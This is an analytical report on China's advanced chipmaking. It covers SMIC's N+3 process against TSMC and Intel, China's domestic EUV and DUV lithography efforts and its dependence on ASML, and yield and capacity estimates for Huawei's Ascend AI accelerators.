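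SMIC's work is better in some respects than the comparison suggests. Its fins are taller and narrower than TSMC's, with a height about 9.5 times their width, against 7.8 times for N6. Tall, narrow fins carry more current for their footprint and give the gate firmer control, but they are difficult to make. The exact ratios are uncertain because the differences are a few nanometres and were measured on a handful of cross-sections.

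Six months earlier, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported real gains in density over SMIC's previous process but found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the company's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the process as approaching 5 nm-class technology. The earlier finding deserves more weight because it came from a comparison of measurements, while the later description came from an announcement about the phone. The earlier finding also agrees with the SemiAnalysis figures, in which TSMC's N5 has roughly 138 million transistors per mm² and N+3 has about 18% fewer.

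Much of the press coverage instead focused on the comparison in SemiAnalysis's headline, between N+3 and Intel's 18A, one of the most advanced processes in production. The smallest metal pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors is 36 nm, looser than SMIC's 32.5 nm, but a single pitch, like a node's name, is a poor measure of how advanced a process is. The layer being compared only makes short connections inside a cell. Intel can use looser wiring because 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. 18A also supports a 32 nm pitch where a designer wants it. N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's densest 18A library. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side and controls it better than a fin does.

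### Why a dense chip can still be slow

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so each generation became faster without getting hotter. Voltage has fallen much less since then. The power that a circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Capacitance is the charge that the wires and gates store per volt. A process that reaches a given clock speed at a 10% lower voltage uses about 19% less power, even if its density is no better.

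The fastest core of the Kirin 9030 phone chip draws 4.5 watts. Apple's small efficiency core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, according to Ahmad and Wagner. That is more than five times as much work per unit of energy.

SMIC's transistors account for only part of that. The large core in Apple's M1, a 2020 design made on TSMC's 5 nm process, also draws about 4.5 watts, so comparing it with Huawei's core roughly separates the effects of design and process. Apple's core is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, which is mostly due to design, and its clock runs 16% faster (1.57 / 1.35) at the same power, which is mostly due to process. The split isn't clean, because a core that does more per cycle needs more transistors, and a denser process fits more of them in the same area.

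TSMC has advertised power savings of around 30% for the same design at equal speed when moving from 7 nm to 5 nm, and about as much again from 5 nm to 3 nm. Together, the two steps would roughly halve power use (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Foundries pick favourable conditions for such claims, but a factor of two is probably closer to N+3's handicap in an accelerator than the factor of five from the phone.

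Accelerators also benefit more from density than a single processor core does, because they consist of thousands of similar arithmetic units working in parallel, and a denser process makes room for more of them. The Kirin's graphics processor has a similar design. On N+3, Huawei fitted six compute units on a die nearly the same size as the previous chip's, which had four. Together with an 11% higher clock speed, the extra units should have made the graphics processor 67% faster (1.5 × 1.11), and Ahmad and Wagner found a 70% gain in one common test. It slightly beats Apple's 2022 phone chip in that test, but the latest Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are about 2.5 times as fast.

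A designer can also use more chip area to save power, by adding units and running each one more slowly. Huawei did this in the AI unit of the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip from September 2026 that stacks two dies. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) reports Huawei's measurements, in which the unit performed the same 29 trillion operations per second at a 63% lower clock frequency, while the voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and power fell by 66%. Power scales with the square of voltage, so the lower voltage alone accounts for a 58% saving. But at that frequency the unit needs 2.7 times as much arithmetic hardware to do the same work, so the saving uses up scarce silicon.

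Phone chips are an imperfect guide to large accelerators, because the dies in data-centre accelerators can be several times the size of a phone processor, which makes defects far more likely to ruin one. For that reason, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that N+3 would not be viable for them. The forecast was based on a phone chip and a new process, and SMIC's yields may have improved since. Epoch AI cites a teardown of an accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910C, but TSMC made its logic dies, so the teardown doesn't show what SMIC can make.

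### From N+1 to N+3

By 2022, SMIC was shipping Bitcoin-mining chips made on N+1, its first 7 nm process. Such chips are small and repetitive, which makes them easier to produce on a new process. Its second 7 nm process, N+2, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phones, and surprised many people in Washington. According to heise online, N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. The Kirin 9000s was still a step backwards for Huawei, whose previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, was made on TSMC's 5 nm process.

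Huawei then stayed on N+2 for two more generations. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reports the same minimum feature sizes in the Kirin 9020, so any gains had to come from design. N+3 followed in the Mate 80 phones in November 2025, 27 months after the Mate 60. Its gate pitch and cell height are each 9.5% smaller, making it about 22% denser if the cells are otherwise alike. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC did all this with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

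The Kirin 9050 Pro did not introduce a newer process. The Chinese hardware channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open, and Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the main computing die is made on N+3 and the second die, which holds cache and other circuits, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, and Huawei named no process at the launch, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*.

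Huawei claims a 55% rise in density, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per mm², figures that IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* quotes alongside photographs of the dies. These figures aren't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's. Huawei's method gives 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, while SemiAnalysis gets 113.4 million for the process used in that chip. Huawei's new figure also counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Dividing by the area of both gives about 119 million per mm² of silicon, which is lower than in the older chip, so stacking makes the package more compact but doesn't make SMIC's transistors smaller.

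The new chip is still faster than its predecessor. 凤凰网's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), relaying Geekerwan's tests, gives it a single-core score of 1,813, up 14% from the Kirin 9030 Pro, and says that its processor cores use over 30% less power at the same clock speed. Apple's A19 Pro scored 3,421. Public listings for the same benchmark average only 1,317 for Huawei's phone, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max’in performansı hayal kırıklığı yarattı*. Huawei's operating system limits the clock speed during this test, so neither Huawei score shows the chip at its best. But even if Geekerwan's score were 15% too low, Apple's core would still be more than 60% faster.

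### Where SMIC could go next

Ahmad and Wagner also estimated what two further processes, which they call N+4 and N+5, might look like if SMIC has to do without EUV. The N+2 density in the table is calculated from its dimensions by the method they used for theirs.

| Process | Status | Gate pitch | Cell height | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | In phones since 2023 | 63 nm | 252 nm | about 93 million |
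| N+3 | In phones since 2025 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 million |
| N+4 | Estimate | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 million |
| N+5 | Estimate | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 million |

The estimates come from simple scaling. For N+4, 113.4 × (57 × 228) / (54 × 198) gives 137.8. It is uncertain whether SMIC can make cells of that size and sell the resulting chips at an acceptable price.

For N+4, SMIC would reduce the number of wires that run through each cell from five to four and move the two types of transistor in it closer together. Wiring between cells would have to tighten from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning and would require quadruple patterning. A second layer, now at 38 nm, would also need quadruple patterning if SMIC keeps its present layout. Each of these changes is plausible alone, and Intel reached a 54 nm gate pitch without EUV. But every additional quadruple-patterned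 layer adds deposition and etching steps, masks and chances of misalignment. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to take longer and cost more than the last one.

N+5 would be harder still, because SMIC would have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. The fab would build the transistors, turn the wafer over, grind it very thin and connect to the transistors from behind, with new alignment problems at each stage. The wires on the front could then be spaced slightly further apart, which would make them easier to pattern. N+5 would roughly match the density of the high-performance library of Intel's 18A, but at a much higher cost. Gate pitch can't shrink much further, since about 48 nm has been the practical limit even for companies with EUV.

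If each later step took 27 months, as the step from N+2 to N+3 did, N+4 would arrive in early 2028 and N+5 in mid-2030. TSMC was producing both N6 and N5 in volume in 2020. By density, SMIC was about five years behind with N+3 and would be about eight years behind with N+4, even if that harder step also took 27 months.

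## Whether China can build its own lithography machines

SMIC prints its advanced chips on DUV machines from ASML. A Chinese EUV machine would reduce SMIC's need for multi-patterning. SMIC could keep buying Chinese DUV machines regardless of US and Dutch export controls, though these machines wouldn't let it make smaller transistors. Chinese engineers have built both kinds of machine, but by December 2026 no chipmaker had confirmed using either in volume production.

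### How an EUV machine works

EUV light is difficult to make and difficult to steer, because almost everything absorbs it, including glass and air. ASML's machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses:

1. A generator fires 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin per second into a vacuum chamber.
2. A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet and turns it into plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light in all directions.
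3. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers part of this light and focuses it on a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine.
4. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is itself a mirror and carries the circuit pattern.
5. The projection mirrors shrink the reflected pattern and focus it on the wafer.
6. The stage moves the wafer to the next position, lines it up with the layers already printed there, and the exposure repeats.

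Much of this hardware comes from other companies. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* lists the key suppliers for ASML's newest model, including Germany's Trumpf for the laser and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, for the light source. Carl Zeiss makes the optics. The Dutch company VDL supplies the wafer stage, which positions the wafer to within a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second. A team at ASML in Connecticut builds the part that holds and moves the mask.

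The mirrors are perhaps the hardest part to copy. Each one has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and even a good one reflects only about 70% of the light. If the light bounces ten times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, about 3% of it arrives (0.7¹⁰). With mirrors that reflect 65%, only about 1.3% arrives, less than half as much. Zeiss needs a year to produce the optical system for ASML's newest model.

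Tin debris from the plasma also settles on the collector mirror and dims it. ASML keeps hydrogen flowing through the chamber to clean the mirror. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who thinks managing the hydrogen and stray particles takes decades of know-how. A fab also needs suitable masks, resists and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask.

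### What a production tool has to do

A prototype lithography machine can succeed by printing a pattern once, but a fab needs a machine that prints thousands of wafers a week with consistently small errors. Four measurements show how close a machine is to meeting that requirement.

Four measures of a lithography machine's performance are light-source power, overlay, throughput and uptime. Power is measured at the intermediate focus because light that doesn't reach that point can't print anything. Overlay is the alignment error between a new layer and the layers beneath it. Throughput, in wafers per hour, depends on both the light and the speed of the stage. Uptime is the share of time the machine is ready to work.

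A weaker light source lowers a lithography machine's output because each wafer needs a longer exposure. Suppose a wafer needs 10 seconds of exposure with a 250-watt source, plus 13 seconds for moving and aligning. The machine prints 157 wafers an hour (3,600 / 23). With a 15-watt source, the exposure takes 167 seconds, and output falls to 20 wafers an hour. The machine would print the same patterns, but a fab would need about eight 15-watt machines to match the output of one 250-watt machine.

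Even a good new machine takes a long time to enter production. A chipmaker typically spends about a year testing it against its existing ASML machines and at least another year qualifying it for individual layers, according to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the team had made the machine much larger to get more power.

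Former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen machine by reverse-engineering their old employer's technology. Many were recently retired and born in China. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and found that former colleagues on the project were also using aliases. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Asia Times notes that it isn't clear whether Lin works on the Shenzhen machine.

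The team salvaged components for the prototype from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on the secondhand market, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so the older machines were presumably DUV models. One of Reuters' sources and another person said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

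Salvaged parts can be enough for one prototype, but a product line needs a steady supply of identical ones. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers could not get mirrors like Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state laboratory, got EUV light into the optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Both dates are for working chips, and volume production is much harder. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first commercial chips made with EUV in 2019. If China also took 18 years, it would sell its first such chips in 2043. It should need less time, because it knows which approach works and employs people who helped make it work. Jeff Koch, a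 SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China is not "starting from zero". But Nikon and Canon also knew the principles of EUV and had decades of experience in lithography, and neither brought an EUV machine to market.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but there is good reason to believe that the project exists. According to Asia Times, the party-aligned Global Times attacked the report without denying that the laboratory existed. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, has since confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography. The dates are less certain than the machine's existence, because people working on such projects often underestimate how long the last steps will take.

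### Langdao's 15-watt light source

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex, founded two years earlier by alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Like ASML's, the source uses a laser and droplets. Langdao says it produces more than 15 watts and can run continuously for over 100 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company didn't switch it on at the fair, so these figures come from Langdao alone.

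ASML introduced sources in the 250-watt class for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, about 17 times as powerful as Langdao's 15 watts. The gap could be larger than 17 times, because ASML measures power at the intermediate focus and Langdao has not said where it measures. Plasma emits light in all directions, so the collector catches only some of it, and the mirror and the gas absorb part of that. If Langdao measured at the plasma and a third of the light survived, its 15 watts would become 5 watts at the intermediate focus. The gap would then be a factor of 50, and the machine in the earlier example would print 7 wafers an hour.

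Tom's Hardware presumes that Langdao measured the 15 watts at the plasma, because the company has not shown a complete collector system. Langdao's other specifications support this. Its laser delivers 1,000 watts, and the company says just over 2% of that becomes EUV light, or a little over 20 watts at the plasma. For 15 watts to reach the intermediate focus after losses of two-thirds, the plasma would have to emit 45 watts, which would require a conversion efficiency of 4.5%. A start-up looking for investors would be unlikely to advertise 2% if it had achieved more than double that.

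The history of ASML's source gives a rough idea of the work ahead. Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts in ASML's machines in 2012 and about 40 watts in a 2013 demonstration. Going from 11 watts to between 125 and 150 took about six years. Asia Times reports that ASML's latest sources produce close to 600 watts, and Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* says the company is aiming for 1,000. Langdao expects to need three to five years, but 世界新聞網's *打破壟斷？* reports that its staff at the fair were talking about volume production of the low-power source, so meeting that schedule still wouldn't produce a source fit for a fab.

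Langdao also says that 90% of the components are Chinese, but doesn't explain whether this is a share of the number of parts or of their value. The other 10% are mainly key parts that it has trouble importing. Chinese companies make versions of these parts, but they are less stable.

Several other Chinese teams are working on the same problem. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology reportedly reaches about 100 watts by adding an electrical discharge to the laser, a method that is hard to scale up much further. EUVIC Optics, which recently raised about $7 million, is replacing the usual carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state one, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its founder says the prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing resists. China will need to do both before it can run an EUV line, but a weak source is enough for them.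 Ahn told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that a South Korean company could make similar-sounding claims about its own EUV source, and that these would mean little for commercial chip production.

### Domestic DUV machines

An immersion DUV machine is much simpler than an EUV machine. A gas laser produces the 193 nm light directly, so the machine doesn't have to collect light from exploding tin, and the light can travel through air and glass. China is also much further along in developing immersion DUV machines.

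On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines. A Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. According to the report, Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and its first customers were to be SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. It has taken in teams from SMEE, China's long-established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up that began testing a DUV prototype in 2025.

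The Financial Times later gave a higher figure of 12 machines by the end of 2026 and named Yuliangsheng as the maker, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share staff and an address, so the two figures probably cover machines from the same production effort.

Huawei coordinates the effort. It invests in the companies that make lenses and light sources, tests the machine on its own production lines and helps to get it into SMIC's fabs. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Bernstein analyst described this as "a project management role". The role matters because a fab loses money on every wafer that an immature machine spoils, and few fabs would test one without pressure from a large customer.

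The main unknown is how well the machine performs, since neither its alignment error nor its throughput is public. For comparison, ASML's leading immersion model prints 330 wafers an hour with an alignment error of 2.5 nm (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). That figure is probably the error between layers printed on two different machines, which is always larger than the error on a single machine. Tests of the Chinese machine have so far concentrated on chips simpler than the AI processors Huawei ultimately wants it for. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote that making "a handful" of these tools isn't the same as making tools for high-volume manufacturing, which have to perform reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

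It is also unclear how much of the machine is made in China. Its projection lenses reportedly come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry told the Financial Times that such lenses could be available on China's secondhand market. If so, the plan for 20 machines in 2027 depends on either finding many more used lenses or developing a working Chinese replacement. Huawei-backed Fujian Zhiqi Photonics is developing one. The light source is another weak point, since Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the market.

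Even if everything goes to plan, China will build few machines. Five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 would add about 7% to the 340 or more DUV machines that Chinese fabs already have, and would raise output by less than that if the new machines are slower. ASML makes about 130 a year. If qualification takes two years, the first Chinese machines will start printing important layers in production around the end of 2028.

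### China's dependence on ASML

Chinese chipmakers have prepared for a long wait for domestic lithography machines by buying ASML's while they can. The Dutch government extended its controls to the best DUV models in 2023, but older ones remained available. China bought €8.92 billion worth of tools from ASML in 2024, or 41% of the company's system sales, according to Nikkei Asia. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's share of ASML's total net sales was 29.1% in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The 2024 share isn't perfectly comparable with the later ones because total net sales include servicing. ASML's sales to other customers have also grown, so the falling share exaggerates the drop in China's purchases.

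The purchases have created a large reserve. The number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report cited in 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*.

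But a lithography machine needs regular attention. Lasers wear out, optics degrade, and the alignment system drifts, so chipmakers rely on ASML for spare parts, software updates and engineers. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

Members of Congress want to close that gap. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which both houses received in April 2026, would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China. It would also restrict sales, parts and servicing for every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that officials can currently approve licences and must judge each subsidiary separately, and that the bill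 would remove this discretion.

The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and Washington could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch foreign minister has said the Netherlands is trying to stop it.

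The servicing ban could have a larger effect than the sales ban in the first few years. Suppose China's 340 machines are available 95% of the time with ASML's help and 80% without it. The lost output would equal that of about 54 machines, more than twice what Aishengna plans to build by the end of 2027. The 80% is an assumption, and nobody outside the fabs knows how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines alone, though they would have an incentive to learn. Hindustan Times cites a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expects the machines would probably end up with Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the equipment apart and mine its data. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) notes that China might also retaliate, for instance by limiting exports of raw materials.

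### How far to trust the forecasts

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. By then, the Shenzhen prototype was already complete. In October 2026, Fouquet still called the likelihood of a major Chinese competitor "pretty low" and said that people had been discussing the possibility for 25 years, according to Asianet Newsable. He added that losing access to ASML's tools would give China much more motivation.

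ASML has a commercial interest in both claims. The first reassures its shareholders, and the second is an argument against the MATCH Act, which IO+ says could cost it up to $9 billion in sales. Still, ASML knows better than anyone how difficult these machines are to build, and people with less at stake mostly agree with it. The bank UBS thinks China is where ASML was in 2004. It expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in volume in two to five years, but not to build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn also thinks China is unlikely to build an EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing within ten years.

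China has beaten such forecasts before. Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* cites the Kirin 9000s and 9030 as evidence that Chinese chipmakers have made much more advanced chips with DUV machines than many experts expected. The EUV prototype also appeared earlier than most analysts expected. Chinese suppliers have become serious competitors in other kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as etching and deposition tools. Bernstein estimates that their share of all chipmaking tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

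However, SMIC made its surprising progress in chips with ASML's lithography machines, and China's record in building its own is poor. By 2025, SMEE had been at work for more than two decades, but its machines in use could still only make 90 nm chips. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine had stood in the fab for a year without working properly. Ahn has yet to hear of anyone using a DUV machine that China announced with much fanfare a few years ago in mass production.

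The new DUV effort has better prospects than SMEE had alone, because it has Huawei's money, former competitors working together, and customers who fear losing their foreign supplier. UBS's range of two to five years seems reasonable, and the early end is plausible for machines that are slower than ASML's but good enough to use. EUV will take longer. If the prototype makes working chips in 2030, as people close to the project expect, and a fab then needs two years to qualify a production version, volume production could begin in 2032 at the earliest. That schedule leaves no time to raise the source's power or learn to make the mirrors in quantity, so the mid-2030s is a better guess. For the rest of this decade, the number of advanced chips China can make will depend mostly on the ASML machines it already has and how well it can keep them running.

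## How many AI processors Chinese fabs can make

No Chinese fab publishes its output of AI chips, so analysts calculate it:

accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield / dies per accelerator

"Wafers per month" here counts only the wafers a fab uses for accelerators, not the advanced wafers it uses for phone processors and other chips. The result is an upper limit, because every accelerator also needs memory and packaging, and memory is currently the tighter limit.

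### Where the figures come from

Die size is the most reliable input, because anyone who buys a chip can open it and measure. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the newer Ascend 950 two of about 400 mm². A wafer 300 mm across has room on paper for 106 of the larger dies, but rectangles leave gaps along a round edge. A common approximation for a die of area A is:

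dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

This gives 80 for the 910C's die. Morgan Stanley used 78, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

The number of wafers is harder to establish. One way to estimate it is from equipment sales, which toolmakers report by country. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024. If the tools to make 1,000 advanced wafers a month cost $200 million, that would buy enough for about 36,000 wafers a month. But Huawei also buys tools to take apart and copy, and sales figures don't show which tools are running.

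Company accounts are regular and audited, but they combine everything a company makes. SMIC's revenue breakdown for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026), lists smartphones (17%), computers and tablets (16%) and consumer electronics (44%), but not AI accelerators. The only yield figures come from leaks and analysts' estimates, which outsiders can't check.

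### Die size and yield

In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and a single defect ruins a die. The average number of defects on a die is its area times the defect density, and the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

At 0.3 defects per cm², the model gives these results:

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
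| Phone processor | 140 mm² | 449 | 66% | 295 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | 143 | 30% | 43 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | 80 | 14% | 11 |

One wafer can therefore yield either 295 phone processors or enough logic dies for about five 910Cs. Patel and colleagues cite this as one reason SMIC allots relatively little of its capacity to Ascend dies.

The same wafer makes about 21 Ascend 950s. Each has only half the peak performance of an H100, compared with roughly three-quarters for the 910C, but the wafer still provides about 11 H100-equivalents instead of 4. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. The advantage is smaller if N+3, the newer process used for the 950, has more defects. TrendForce describes the older N+2 as China's most stable advanced process, with the best yield. At 0.5 defects per cm², N+3 would give about 5 H100-equivalents per wafer,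 barely more than the 910C gives at 0.3.

Real defects tend to cluster, for instance where a scratch crosses the wafer. A cluster wastes many defects on a few dies and spares the others, so the simple model is too pessimistic about large dies. Murphy's model, a standard refinement, lets the defect density vary from place to place:

yield = ((1 − e^(−area × density)) / (area × density))²

Allowing for some clustering of defects raises the estimated yield of the 665 mm² die from 14% to 19%, but the phone processor's only from 66% to 67%. Models that assume stronger clustering put the large die's yield at about 25%.

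Designers can gain even more by selling dies with faulty parts switched off. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing units active. Suppose identical cores fill 60% of the 665 mm² die, and Huawei accepts dies with at most one defect in the cores. The chance of no defect in the other 40% is 45%, and the chance of at most one in the cores is 66%. The combined yield is 30%, more than twice the simple figure. Allowing a second defect in the cores would raise it to 40%.

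A reported yield therefore means little without a definition of a good die, which published figures rarely include. Morgan Stanley put the yield of Ascend dies at 30% for 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Zafar, who relied on a snippet of the bank's report on social media. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% for SMIC's 7 nm chips in general. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* repeats a Financial Times report of "less than a third", which could mean a third of all dies or a third of TSMC's yield. The estimates for 2025 range from about 30% to just under 50%.

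The forecast of a 70% yield is ambitious. To reach it with only flawless 665 mm² dies, SMIC would need a defect density of about 0.05 per cm², roughly half what TSMC achieved with its 7 nm process. If Huawei accepts dies with one defect among the cores, SMIC would only need to match TSMC's density of about 0.1 per cm².

### SMIC's advanced capacity

Estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, based on accounts from people briefed on the matter, gives fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for all of China at the start of 2026.

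Part of the gap may come from the difference between installed capacity and actual output. A production line that lacks one type of tool, or that engineers are still adjusting, counts as installed capacity but produces little.

SMIC's accounts offer a rough check. The company shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 8-inch wafers in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $3.01 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so shipments came to about 430,000 12-inch wafers a month. If SMIC charges $10,000 for an advanced wafer, selling 60,000 a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, or 60% of its revenue. The other 370,000 would then sell for only about $1,100 each, which seems too low in a year of rising prices. If SMIC sold 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the others would sell for about $2,000 each, which is more believable.

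The assumed wafer price is probably low, since the Financial Times' sources said SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm wafers. A higher price would make an output of 60,000 wafers a month even harder to reconcile with SMIC's accounts. SMIC's advanced output in 2026 is therefore more likely to be between 20,000 and 40,000 wafers a month than near 60,000, even if its installed capacity is larger.

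### The plan for 100,000 wafers

Two people told Nikkei Asia that China wants to raise its output of advanced chips to 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. One of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. The expansion involves SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei.

People in the industry doubt the schedule. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that expanding quickly remains hard with so many restrictions on equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that, according to SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, the company bought some key machines early but may not yet have the supporting ones, so some of the new equipment might not form production lines in 2026. Zhao expected SMIC's total capacity to grow by about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during the year. The plan requires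 adding at least 80,000 a month, all of them advanced, and much of SMIC's growth is probably in older processes.

Lithography alone wouldn't prevent China from making 100,000 advanced wafers a month. If each wafer goes through an immersion DUV machine 50 times, and each machine handles 200 wafers an hour for 80% of the month, one machine could support about 2,300 wafers a month, and 100,000 would take 43 machines. China has at least 340 DUV machines, though memory makers and older lines use many of them. Another 500,000 wafers a month would take more than 200 additional machines, far more than Chinese lithography companies plan to build in the next few years.

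The bank UBS is more optimistic, citing industry contacts who described a target of 150,000 to 160,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware takes UBS's "advanced" category to include 28 nm and 22 nm chips, which are much easier to make, so the target doesn't support Nikkei's figure for 7 nm and 5 nm.

### Hua Hong, Huali and Huawei's own fabs

The first new source of 7 nm chips is likely to be Huali, the contract chipmaking business of the Hua Hong group. It planned to be able to make a few thousand wafers a month at its Fab 6 in Shanghai by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Huawei was helping, as were equipment suppliers including SiCarrier, which Huawei backs. The chip designer Biren was using the line to make the first test chips of a design.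 Reuters could not find out how Huali had developed the process, but SMIC has licensed its own processes to the group, which may explain it.

Huawei reportedly plans to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The US Commerce Department has sent letters to block equipment shipments to Huali, according to TrendForce (2026).

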